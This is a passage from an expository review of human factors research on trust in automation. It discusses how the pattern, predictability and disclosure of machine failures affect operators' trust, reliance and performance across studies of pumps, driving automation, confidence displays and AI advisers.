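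Whether clustered or evenly spaced failures are easier to predict depends on how the operator forecasts as well as on the machine. Suppose a machine fails on 10 of 100 trials, either on trials 41 to 50 or on every tenth trial. An operator who always expects the next trial to go like the last one would be wrong only twice with the clustered failures, at the start of the cluster and just after it ends. With the evenly spaced failures she would be wrong 19 times, because she would miss all 10 failures and wrongly expect another after each of the first nine. An operator who counts in tens would make no mistakes with the evenly spaced failures once she had found the rule.

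Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, varied when errors occurred during a session. Participants drove a simulated agricultural vehicle while doing a tracking task by hand, and an imperfect system warned them of obstacles. The system made errors throughout the session, only in the first half, or only in the second half. The more recent the errors, the less participants trusted the system and the less reliable they judged it to have been. Participants whose warnings had worked well for the last half hour might reasonably have decided that the early problem was over, but their estimates of the system's reliability over the whole session were biased.

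Sanchez also varied the kind of error, and people seem to have made use of the regularity. Their reliance depended on whether the system tended to give false alarms or to miss obstacles, and on whether an alarm was sounding at the time. If a system's only fault is to give false alarms, a driver can believe it when it is silent and check for herself when it sounds. If it only misses obstacles, she should do the reverse. Older adults also adjusted their behaviour to the system, but more slowly, and people with experience of farm vehicles relied less on the alarms than people without it. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, in *Dynamics of Drivers’ Trust in Warning Systems*, found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake.

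Studies disagree about whether early or recent failures affect trust more. Lee and See cite a study in which people who experienced early unreliability continued to trust and use a system less after it had improved. Sanchez found that recent errors mattered more. Part of the difficulty is that a single rating at the end of a session is influenced most by whatever happened last, while an average over the session includes more ratings made after an early failure than after a late one. An experimenter can avoid both problems by collecting ratings repeatedly and comparing those made immediately before and after each failure.

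### Watching trust rebuild during a drive

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) did this in a driving simulator. Their 40 drivers had little or no experience of automated driving. The simulated car steered and kept its speed on a 33-kilometre stretch of motorway, and the drivers could watch YouTube videos on a tablet. They remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. Each person made three drives of about 15 minutes and, eight times per drive, rated how much they trusted the system at that moment on a scale from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

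The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, the drivers faced heavy rain and poor visibility, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told the drivers that half their pay depended on how the drive went (everyone received the full amount). Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77. Drivers took over 3.32 times on average, up from 1.32, and spent 27% of the time looking at the video, down from 42%. Trust and reliance fell together, but the experiment does not show how much of the change was due to the drifting, because the weather and the pay terms changed too, and all the drivers did the two drives in the same order.

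In the third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. For half the drivers this happened within the first 10 kilometres, and for the others in the last third of the drive. Ebinger and colleagues expected the early failures to reduce trust more, because drivers would understand the system less well then. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.629).

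Among drivers who had the early swerves, trust fell immediately after the first one. It had risen significantly by the rating taken 10 seconds after the second one ended, and it kept rising for two more ratings before levelling off. The second swerve therefore seems to have done little to interrupt the recovery, perhaps because the drivers half expected it or because it confirmed that the car would straighten itself out. They also looked at the road more after the failure, but this extra attention rose and faded quickly, while trust took longer to recover.

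Ebinger and colleagues attribute the slow recovery to mental models. In their account, an unexpected failure contradicts the driver's understanding of the system, and trust returns as the driver revises that understanding to include the failure. This is plausible, but they did not measure mental models, and they recommend that future studies do so. Their design also makes the explanation harder to accept, because the swerves had no cause in the weather or the road and the drivers had received no information about the system's limits. The drivers could therefore learn little except that the car sometimes swerved. Trust may have returned simply because the car drove well for several minutes. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) reports a comparable result, which Jieun Lee summarises as a brief drop in trust after an error within a general rise. People can evidently regain trust in a machine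 without being able to predict when it will next fail.

### Foreseeing a fault and correcting for it

A more basic problem with comparing constant and variable faults is that a constant fault is easier to correct as well as easier to foresee. Suppose an operator wants 20 litres per second from a pump that always delivers 10% too much. She can type in 18.2 and get 20. If the pump instead varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.4 litres per second, no choice of target will remove the variation. The constant fault is initially five times as large, but it is smaller once she has compensated for it. She might therefore trust the pump with the constant fault more because she gets better results from it, not because the fault is predictable.

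The constant fault does more damage than the variable one when nobody corrects it. A pump that removes 2 litres per second too much will take an extra 160 litres in 80 seconds from a vat that should hold about 500. Random errors mostly cancel out, so if the variable pump had a new random error every second, its total error over the same period would typically be only 3 or 4 litres in either direction. This may be why Jieun Lee's operators scored worst with the constant fault.

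Operators' ability to correct for a constant fault could also explain why the two pump experiments disagree. Muir and Moray's operators controlled the pump by hand most of the time, so they could easily adjust their targets. Jieun Lee's operators mostly left the pump to the automatic controller, which gave them no target to adjust. On this account, the constant fault was nearly harmless in the original experiment and quite harmful in the replication, and trust depended on how much harm it did. However, Lee's operators also failed to identify the fault, so predictability could explain the disagreement too. The display results slightly favour predictability, since a wrong reading does not itself spoil any milk. Even there, an operator can mentally take 10% off a display that always reads too high, but cannot make a similar correction to one that fluctuates.

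To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary them independently, for instance with four versions of the pump:

| | The operator can correct the error | The operator cannot correct the error |
|---|---|---|
| The error is foreseeable | The pump always delivers 10% too much, and she chooses the target | The pump always delivers 10% too much, and the computer fixes the target |
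| The error is not foreseeable | The pump errs at random, and a dial lets her cancel each error as it appears | The pump errs at random, and she has no dial |

Operators should trust the pumps in the top row more than those below them if being able to predict faults matters, and the pumps on the left more than those on the right if being able to correct faults matters. The experimenter would also have to ensure that each fault spoiled about the same amount of milk in the two versions where operators can't correct it. Neither Muir and Moray's design nor Jieun Lee's includes these comparisons.

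Victor Riley's experiments in the 1990s concern what people know about a fault. Lee and See credit him with the finding that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. This is better evidence for foresight than the pump experiments offer, because prior knowledge gives a person foresight without any practice in dealing with the fault. But a person who knows what the fault is may also be able to work out how to avoid it. The finding is also about reliance rather than trust, and Jieun Lee notes that in Riley's work, risk and workload may have influenced the choice between manual and automatic control more than trust did. She also quotes his definition of trust as an operator's subjective estimate of the probability that the automation's next action will be correct, which is almost a definition of a forecast. If a researcher measures trust that way, an operator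 who correctly expects a failure must count as trusting the machine less at that moment, even if she accepts the failure calmly.

Few of these experimenters asked people about their ability to predict. While the car was moving, Ebinger and colleagues asked only about trust, and Sanchez had participants estimate how reliable the warning system had been in the past. The item in Muir and Moray's questionnaire about predicting the pump's behaviour from moment to moment comes closest to measuring felt predictability. In Jieun Lee's replication, answers to this item accounted for between 42% and 83% of the variation in overall trust, depending on the stage of the experiment, although the item about counting on the pump accounted for more at every stage. But she took those figures from training sessions and from the one plant in which both the pump and its display were accurate. They show that operators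 who found a working pump predictable also tended to trust it. The item does not mention faults or require a forecast that anyone could check, so an operator could rate the pump as highly predictable because she knew how it would fail or because she had never noticed it failing.

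## Experiments that tell users when or why a system fails

Most operators of the simulated milk plant never worked out what was wrong with the pump. Experimenters can spare people that work by describing a system's failures in advance. The description can explain why the system fails, as in "Shadows can cause this aid to make errors," or identify which cases to doubt, as in "This aid gets most photographs taken at dusk wrong." A single sentence can do both, but many only explain why.

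Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, studied how explaining why an automated aid might err affects people's trust in it and reliance on it. In three studies, students at Cameron University looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided with the aid's help whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who received the explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

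The explanation therefore remedied undertrust, but it also raised trust in bad aids. A manufacturer could use it to restore trust in a good aid that had made a few visible mistakes, or to protect a poor aid from distrust it deserved. This illustrates why Wischnewski and her colleagues refused to count a rise in trust as an improvement in calibration.

### Why a reason can reassure without helping

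Suppose an aid misjudges 20 slides in every 100, and the experimenter truthfully explains that shadows shaped like a person confuse it. Suppose also that all 20 of the misjudged slides contain such a shadow. How useful the explanation is depends on how many of the other slides contain one as well. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the aid is wrong about a slide with a shadow is

P(error | shadow) = P(shadow | error) × P(error) / P(shadow)

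If 80 of the 100 slides contain a shadow, this is 1 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. If only 25 slides contain one, it is 1 × 0.2 / 0.25, or 80%. The explanation is true in both cases, but in the first it hardly helps users tell failures from successes.

A student who is right about 70% of slides unaided should therefore act on the explanation only in the second case. If she judges the 25 shadowed slides herself and follows the aid on the rest, her expected score is 75 + 17.5 = 92.5, compared with 80 if she always follows the aid. If she does the same when 80 slides have shadows, she scores 20 + 56 = 76, which is worse than if she had been given no explanation. She also needs to be able to see the cue before she decides, which is impossible if the failures are caused by interference in the aid's sensor, because it doesn't show on the slide.

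A plausible explanation for why a reason would increase trust, even if it doesn't help the student spot errors, is that it suggests the fault is limited. An unexplained error could mean almost anything about the aid, including that it was built badly throughout. Given a reason, she can excuse the errors she has seen and assume that the aid works well otherwise. This inference is sensible when the fault really is limited, but she can't check how limited it is. The reason may also give her an illusion of understanding, so that the aid feels more predictable but she predicts its performance no more accurately. An experimenter could test this account by asking students, before each slide, whether the aid would get it right and how sure they were.

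### Errors from noise and errors of calculation

The cause of an error also determines whether more information can reveal it. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a Colorado State University thesis, Short (2026) asked people to decide whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if more than 6 inches of snow fell. An automated forecast that was either 70% or 90% reliable predicted the snowfall. Some participants also saw raw data behind the forecast.

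Short ran one experiment with 208 participants in which the forecast failed because weather is noisy, and another with 163 participants in which it failed because the algorithm miscalculated. Participants can catch a miscalculation before acting on the forecast, because the raw data disagree with it. When the weather causes the error, the raw data agree with the forecast and both turn out wrong. The weather's unpredictability explains these errors, but participants can't tell from the data which forecasts will be wrong.

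She can still tell which forecasts are risky to act on if she knows the rule for closing the school, even though the errors are random. Short points out that if 3 inches are forecast and 5 fall, the error does no harm because the school should stay open either way. An error of the same size that crosses the threshold leads to the wrong decision. Suppose snowfall is equally likely to be 2 inches below the forecast, exactly as forecast, or 2 inches above it. A forecast of 5 inches will then lead to a wrong decision a third of the time, and a forecast of 2 inches never will.

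Participants generally trusted the forecasts highly. They trusted the forecast more, depended on it more and made more accurate decisions when it was 90% reliable, though they depended on it less than they should have. The raw data tended to help most when the forecast was less reliable. Short expected that people might forgive noise more readily than miscalculation, which is plausible because a forecaster can't control noise. But she studied the two kinds of error in separate experiments, so differences in trust between them would be harder to interpret than differences between randomly assigned groups.

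Short also cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) of experiments on transparency, meaning information about what automation is doing and why. The meta-analysis separates routine performance from performance when the automation fails. The figures are effect sizes, and a negative effect size for errors means people made fewer errors.

| Effect of more transparency on | Routine performance | When the automation fails |
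|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The increases in trust and dependence were larger when the automation failed, and the reduction in errors was smaller. This somewhat resembles the result with the camouflaged soldiers. But errors did fall, even during failures, so some of these displays must have given people useful information. Transparency covers raw data, confidence ratings and explanations of how a system works, and an average across all of them can't show which kind reduced errors.

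### Naming the risky situations

A more direct approach is to tell people which situations a system handles badly. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, did this with air traffic controllers who used an automated tool to help them detect conflicts between aircraft in a real-time simulation. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable in "Free Flight" scenarios, in which certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group received a small amount of training that included a warning about this.

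The trained controllers trusted the tool less in Free Flight than the untrained ones did, as Masalonis had predicted. Their trust had therefore gained the kind of specificity that Lee and See describe. However, their overall performance was no better. They were more likely to report both real and false conflicts, but no better at telling them apart. The extra reports may still have been worthwhile if missing a conflict is far worse than raising a false alarm.

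The inspector's rule from earlier, to rely on an aid when it is more likely to be right than you are, suggests why the warning did not help more. Controllers learned from the warning that the tool was worse in Free Flight, but they also needed to know whether it was worse than they were. Aircraft that leave their flight plans are probably harder for people to predict too. If, for example, the tool's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% in those scenarios and a controller's falls from 85% to 70%, she should still follow the tool. The warning also covered whole scenarios, and most of the tool's judgements within a bad scenario could still have been right.

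Masalonis also asked controllers how far they accepted the tool's judgements without question, which bears on whether prediction replaces trust. In the untrained group, those who trusted the tool more were more likely to accept its judgements unquestioningly. There was no such relationship in the trained group, as one would expect if controllers who know where a tool is weak follow that knowledge rather than their general attitude. The trained group was also more inclined overall to accept the tool's judgements without question, which was usually the right thing to do. Perhaps they could relax in normal traffic because they knew where the tool was weak. But the scale was new and relied on controllers' reports of their own behaviour, and a relationship can easily fail to show up in one group by chance.

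Designers more often disclose a single reliability figure, which is easier to produce but less useful. It may well improve the calibration of a user who had been ignoring a good aid, but if she then always follows the aid, she will accept all its errors. A figure for each type of error is a little more informative. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes Canadian military research in which soldiers learned how reliable a target detector was and how likely it was to detect a soldier as opposed to a civilian. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told the magazine that participants who knew about the detector's bias identified targets more in accordance with it. They also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias. His first remark is hard to interpret because people who act in accordance with a bias may be making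 good use of the detector's strengths or may simply have adopted its errors.

### Systems that report their own confidence

A system can also warn users by showing how confident it is in each answer. Spain and Bliss tested such a display in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, citing McGuirl and Sarter (2006) for the idea that it lets people decide case by case instead of following advice blindly. Forty-one students looked at simulated radar images for one second each and said whether an enemy target was present. On most trials, an aid then reported that it was 75%, 50% or 25% confident that there was one. At each confidence level, the percentage matched the share of images that contained a target. After each answer, the students learned whether they had been right.

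Spain and Bliss report how often, on average, students said "target" and how often they said it when there was no target. The last two columns of this table, for the clearer images, are calculated from those averages. Each row covers 24 images.

| Aid's confidence | Images with a target | Times students reported a target | False alarm rate | False alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
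| 75% | 18 | 18.4 | 63% | 3.8 | 16.8 |
| 50% | 12 | 12.5 | 40% | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| 25% | 6 | 8.2 | 26% | 4.7 | 16.8 |

Students clearly used the display. Spain and Bliss conclude that the students calibrated their compliance to the aid's confidence, but with the drawback that the false alarm rate also rose. They compare this rise to automation bias, the habit of using a machine's output as a substitute for thinking.

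That criticism seems too harsh. The false alarm rate is calculated only from images without a target, and there were just 6 of these when the aid was 75% confident, compared with 18 when it was 25% confident. The number of false alarms was actually lowest when the aid was most confident. People who learn that a target is probably present should need less evidence to report one, so they will raise false alarms on a larger share of the images without a target.

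If anything, the students made too little use of the display. If they had reported a target every time the aid showed 75% confidence, they would have got 18 of 24 images right instead of about 17, without looking at any of them. Never reporting a target at 25% confidence would also have given them 18. When the aid's figure gave no useful information, they got about 15 right by looking, so their own judgment helped, but less than the aid's figure could. They seem to have matched the percentage of images on which they reported a target to the percentage on the screen, which feels reasonable but produces fewer correct answers.

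In the same experiment, a favourable description of the aid reassured students without helping them. Half read that it was a highly advanced system with sophisticated algorithms and superior test scores, and the other half read that it was obsolete. The description made no reliable difference when the images were clear. When the images were poor and the aid was 50% confident, which is no better than chance, students who thought it was advanced reported a target 15.7 times out of 24, compared with 12.8 times for the others. Only 12 of those 24 images contained a target.

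Spain and Bliss's aid gave accurate figures. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied what happens when a system's confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI that described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles unaided.

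The AI's confidence matched its correctness on 8 puzzles, where it was either right and highly confident or wrong and only slightly confident. Its confidence was misleading on 7 puzzles, where it was either wrong and highly confident or right and only slightly confident. On the other 5 it was moderately confident. After participants saw the AI's advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) on the puzzles where its confidence matched its correctness, and by 2 points (0 to 4) on those where its confidence was misleading.

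These figures compare different answers from one AI, not a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one. Calibration normally describes a system's record over many cases. About 80% of the answers that a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence are right, and the other 20% are confident mistakes. Fregosi and colleagues applied the word to single answers, and every participant saw the same AI give both calibrated and miscalibrated ones. Its high and low confidence matched its correctness on 8 of 15 puzzles, which is hardly better than chance. The experiment therefore shows that people believe such labels and do better on the puzzles where the labels happen to be right. It does not show whether they would learn to ignore an AI whose labels were always misleading.

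The measures of bias support this reading. The researchers calculated the ratio of how often people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one to how often they kept it. The ratio was 0.46 when the AI was highly confident and 0.14 when it was only slightly confident. They report the same two figures for misleading and accurate confidence, because a wrong answer given with high confidence is misleading by definition. The ratio of how often people kept a wrong answer to how often they accepted the AI's correction was about 0.5 when the AI was highly confident and about 6 when it was only slightly confident. So low confidence did more harm by leading people to reject correct advice than high confidence did by leading them to accept wrong answers. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have scored 10 out of 20, about twice what people in the pilot study scored alone.

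Participants rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale). They rated advice with accurate confidence only slightly higher than advice with misleading confidence (2.21 versus 2.09). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people intuitively sensed when the confidence was misleading. This may explain the small difference, but everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with accurate confidence and those with misleading confidence may also have differed in difficulty or in how convincing the AI's answers looked.

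When a system displays its confidence with each answer, the user no longer needs a theory about shadows or snow to predict when it will fail. Her felt predictability can then be high even if she doesn't understand the system, but it is justified only if the system's forecasts of its own failures are reliable. If those forecasts are poor, she is in the same position as the driver with the theory about faded paint, except that her expectations came from the system.

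### Making users look for the errors

Users can study a system's mistakes directly instead of depending on the information it gives about itself. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to teach people to do this by having them debug an AI. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed at the hotel. They first judged each review alone, then saw the AI's prediction, with the ten most influential words coloured to show which answer each word supported. They did not learn how accurate the AI was.

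All participants except a control group also worked through eight reviews in a debugging exercise. They corrected highlights that seemed wrong and said whether the AI's verdict was right. The program then showed them whether the verdict was right and which highlights they had missed. In one example, the AI had treated the words "hotel" and "Monaco" as signs of deception, although such words are usually neutral. Half the verdicts were wrong, and half the explanations did little to help participants find the answer. One group saw the reviews in random order, another began with the AI's best work, and a third began with its worst.

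He et al. hoped the exercise would teach participants when to rely on the AI. It improved neither their estimates of the AI's performance nor how appropriately they relied on it, and they relied on it less afterwards. The researchers think that seeing the AI's weaknesses early led participants to underestimate it, and that overestimating their own ability may have made this worse.

Part of the problem may be that the exercise taught participants most clearly that the AI makes mistakes, and the obvious response to that is to rely on it less everywhere. The researchers had deliberately balanced the AI's successes and failures, so a participant who took the eight reviews as typical would have concluded that it was wrong half the time. She would also have struggled to find a pattern in the failures, because the researchers chose the reviews for how helpful their highlights were and left it to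 chance which verdicts were right. She could learn that the AI misreads "Monaco" and still not know whether it would misjudge a review that mentions Monaco, since nine other highlighted words also affect the verdict.

This is the opposite of the result with the camouflaged soldiers, where information about errors made people rely on the aid more. The two results are compatible because Dzindolet's students had a reason to excuse the errors, while He's participants had to search for the errors and saw them up close. In both studies, the information seems to have done little to help people identify the next failure, so they could only adjust their general level of trust. The tone of the information may have determined whether that trust rose or fell. A better exercise would use errors that share a visible feature, show them about as often as they really happen, and then test people on new cases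 with and without the feature.

### What to teach drivers

A correct forecast of failure helps drivers only if they act on it in time. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, had 40 drivers use a simulated car in several sessions over three weeks. The car steered itself and kept its distance from the car ahead, but the automation could stop working in bends, on roads with erased markings, in traffic jams and in fog. Some drivers had a basic visual display. Others had an interface that used sounds, vibrations in the steering wheel and an indicator in their peripheral vision to show how close the automation was to its limits.

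For bends, the idea behind the indicator is to look ahead. Steering automation may give up when the car's sideways acceleration is too great, and this depends on the car's speed *v* and the radius *r* of the bend:

sideways acceleration = v² / r

In a bend with a radius of 250 metres, a car at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) has a sideways acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. At 72 km/h (20 metres per second), the acceleration is 1.6. If the automation's limit were 2, it would keep the faster car in its lane for only part of the bend, but the slower car for all of it. A driver who has learned that sharp bends are a problem would not know which outcome to expect. An indicator that combines the car's speed with a map of the road could show her before she reached the bend.

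The richer interface improved drivers' knowledge of the automation's limits. It also improved their attention, their awareness of what the automation was doing and their trust, though these effects depended on the situation. But better knowledge did not necessarily lead to better driving when the automation disengaged. Monsaingeon and colleagues changed the sounds, vibrations and indicator together, so it is unclear which of them taught the drivers most. The results suggest that a driver can know the car is about to hand over the steering and still handle the handover badly, because taking over is a skill that takes practice.

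Similarly, before the drive, an instructor can teach drivers about the system's limitations, such as difficulty with faded lines, sharp bends and fog, or can teach them that they are responsible for the car whatever the system is doing.

Drivers cannot watch everything equally well for hours, so teaching them a system's limitations lets them save their attention for the places where trouble is likely. But any list of limitations is incomplete, and a driver may treat whatever is missing from it as safe. The driver with the theory about faded paint does this with a single limitation. Teaching responsibility avoids the problem because it applies even to failures that nobody foresaw. However, it doesn't help the driver decide where to look, and it requires a steady vigilance that people with other things to do have rarely shown in monitoring experiments.

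Whether it is better to teach drivers a list of failure conditions or only that they are responsible depends on how complete the list is. Suppose lane keeping fails on 10 of every 1,000 stretches of road, and the list covers the conditions behind 6 of those failures. A driver who learns the list catches all 6, but she pays so little attention elsewhere that she catches only a tenth of the other 4, for an average of 6.4. A driver who has learned only that she is responsible watches every stretch equally and catches a fraction *w* of the failures. She does better than the first driver if *w* is above 0.64, which is hard to sustain over a thousand mostly uneventful stretches. If the list covered only 3 of the 10 failures, the first driver would catch 3.7 on average, and the second would do better with any *w* above 0.37.

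An instructor can also teach both the list of failures and the rule about responsibility, and probably should. The driver learns from the list where to concentrate, and from the rule not to look away for long anywhere else. But she may remember the list and forget the rule, because the list is concrete and every failure that matches it seems to confirm it. To find out whether that has happened, a researcher would have to include a failure that is not on the list, since a driver who has learned only the list will handle the listed failures just as well as one who has learned both.

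## Whether people who know the failures rely more wisely

In Masalonis's study, air traffic controllers learned in training where their tool was weak, but this did not help them tell real conflicts from false ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) instead let people discover a system's failures for themselves and paid them according to how well they used what they found.

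### Learning when Marvin is wrong

Bansal and colleagues define a system's error boundary as the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. This differs from the decision boundary, which separates cases by the answer the system gives. For a program that sorts parts, the decision boundary lies between the parts it labels sound and those it labels defective, but the error boundary might separate small round parts from all the others.

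Their participants were 25 workers per condition from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line, and an AI system called Marvin recommended whether to treat each object as defective. A worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, while computing earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random so that workers could not get better at spotting defects themselves and could earn money only by learning when to accept Marvin's recommendations.

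If *a* is the probability that Marvin is right about an object, accepting earns on average

4a − 16(1 − a) = 20a − 16 cents

This is positive only when *a* is above 0.8. If Marvin were right about 80% of objects, a worker who accepted everything and a worker who computed everything would both earn nothing on average. Knowing Marvin's average accuracy would not help either of them.

Over the rounds, the workers' earnings moved closer to those of someone who knew exactly when Marvin would err. One worker's record shows how this happened. Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. After an early loss she began to override it on small red circles, but she kept losing money on small blue ones. She then learned to override those too, made one more mistake on a small red one, and made few after about round 45. For much of the game her theory was true but too narrow, like the driver's theory about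 faded paint. But she lost money promptly whenever her theory failed, whereas a driver may not notice a small drift towards the edge of the lane.

A theory can also be too broad, as when a worker overrides Marvin on all small shapes. A theory that is too broad costs her 4 cents for each good recommendation she rejects, while one that is too narrow costs her 16 cents for each bad recommendation she accepts. A worker who cannot decide between a broad theory and a narrow one should therefore start with the broad one.

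### Simple patterns and random errors

Bansal and colleagues varied how simple Marvin's error boundary was. Marvin failed either on a single combination of features, such as red squares, or on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Workers earned more with the single combination. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, probably because there were more possible patterns to consider. With three features that each have two values, there are 12 pairs like "small and circular", and with five features there are 40.

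However, when Marvin failed on only one combination of features, workers did better if that combination specified more features, even though this made it longer to describe. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific. "Small red circles" covers fewer objects than "circles", so workers can safely accept Marvin's recommendations on more of the remaining objects.

The researchers also varied how random the errors were. In some conditions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that matched the pattern, and in one condition it also failed on 15% of the objects that didn't match. The average earnings in this table follow from the payoffs.

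| Errors on matching objects | Errors on other objects | Accepting a matching object earns | Accepting another object earns | Share of workers choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | 4 cents | Rose over time |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | 4 cents | Rose over time |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | 4 cents | Rose over time |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | 1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

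Bansal and colleagues conclude that workers find it hard to learn a pattern when errors occur on both sides of the boundary. This is plausible, because an error on an object that should be safe looks like evidence against the correct pattern. But the last condition also gave workers less reason to act on the pattern once they had learned it. Accepting a safe object earned only 1 cent on average, with a 15% chance of losing 16 cents, so a cautious worker could have understood Marvin quite well and still pressed "compute".

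The experiment can't separate these explanations because it recorded only what workers did. With these payoffs, a worker should press "compute" even if she thinks Marvin is 75% likely to be right, so pressing it doesn't show that she expected Marvin to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying. Some of those workers may have tried and failed to find the pattern, so the results probably make learning look easier than it is.

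Even so, this is better evidence for the value of regular failures than the pump experiments offer. The workers could not repair or compensate for Marvin's errors, so a regular pattern could help them only if they recognised the cases that fitted it. Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with the same accuracy can lead to different team performance. Such comparisons remain uncommon, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) describes little earlier research on different patterns of AI errors.

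Knowledge of an error boundary can also go out of date. In another 2019 paper, Bansal and colleagues found that updating an AI to a more accurate version can hurt team performance if the new version fails in different places. Suppose Marvin errs on 20 small circles in every 100 objects, and a worker who knows this overrides it on all of them. She earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. An update then halves the errors to 10, all on large squares. If she keeps overriding the small circles and accepting everything else, she earns 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents, which is less than before even though Marvin is more accurate.

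### Why matching the average may not help

Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, examined how the calibration of trust is associated with performance on a task that people do with an automated aid. Whether a strong association appears depends on how the researcher defines calibration.

One possible measure is the gap between a person's average trust and the aid's average reliability. Another is how closely trust follows reliability as it changes. The two measures can rank the same users in opposite orders. Suppose an aid is right 90%, 70%, 80% and 60% of the time in four successive sessions. A user who rates her trust at 75 out of 100 every time has no average gap, but her ratings reflect none of the changes. A user whose ratings are 60, 40, 50 and 30 follows every change exactly but is 30 points too low throughout.

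Neither measure shows whether a user can tell which of the aid's answers are wrong. Suppose a bank clerk labels 100 payments as honest or fraudulent with an aid that is right about 70 of them. When she rejects the aid's answer, she gives the opposite one. This table compares four ways she might use the aid.

| How the clerk uses the aid | Right answers she follows (of 70) | Wrong answers she follows (of 30) | Payments she labels correctly |
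|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 70 answers and rejects exactly the wrong ones | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Follows 70 answers chosen at random | 49 | 21 | 58 |
| Follows 70 answers, including all the wrong ones | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Follows every answer | 70 | 30 | 70 |

In the first three rows, the clerk follows the aid 70% of the time, which equals its reliability, but her score ranges from 40 to 100. A clerk who follows every answer relies on the aid more often than its reliability warrants, yet still scores higher than one who follows a random 70% of its answers. Like the inspector with the blurred photographs, the clerk needs to know which cases to take over.

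Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated would not solve the problem, because the driver with the theory about faded paint would probably give herself a high score. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* uses such a self-assessment because the study did not measure how well the system performed.

### Trust and self-confidence

In Gao and Lee's model, people use a machine when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. Much of the support for this idea comes from work with a simulated pasteurisation plant. In his 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (also the title of his 1994 article with Moray), John Lee fitted a model to operators' use of three automatic controllers. His thesis model combined trust and self-confidence over time with each operator's bias, and it accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5%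 of the variation in use. It also described operators' behaviour under different fault conditions, and the biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation.

These percentages are impressive, but they apply to the whole model, so they do not show how much trust or self-confidence contributed. They also describe how operators used the controllers, which may not have been how they should have used them. In another experiment, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, so they collected the most evidence about the controllers they already doubted.

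An operator may also use automation because she has no good alternative. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real-world automation system, mentions that participants in the pasteurisation research used the automation when they could no longer manage by hand, for instance during faults. Judged by their use at such moments, their trust would seem to have risen just as the machine became less reliable.

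Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, directly tested the comparison between trust and self-confidence. Eighty students in Tel Aviv looked at pictures of vertical bars and judged from their length whether each product was faulty, as half of them were. The students first worked alone, then with a system that showed "Sort out" in red or "Pass" in green. The system was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the others. After practice, only half of each group kept getting feedback on whether each decision was right.

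Wiczorek and Meyer used d′ to measure how well people tell faulty products from sound ones, regardless of any bias toward one answer. The last column converts each d′ into the share of answers that someone without that bias would get right.

| Who decides | d′ | Equivalent share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| Better system alone | 2.60 | 90% |
| Students with the better system and feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
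| Students with the better system, no feedback | 2.00 | 84% |
| Worse system alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Students with the worse system and feedback | 1.61 | 79% |
| Students with the worse system, no feedback | 1.60 | 79% |

Students without feedback used the better system too little and did not score significantly higher than people working alone. Those with the worse system used it too much and did worse than people working alone. Before the main task, they had rated their trust in it at 2.53 out of 5, well below the students' average self-confidence of 3.48. If they had chosen between the system and their own judgment by whichever rating was higher, they would have ignored the system.

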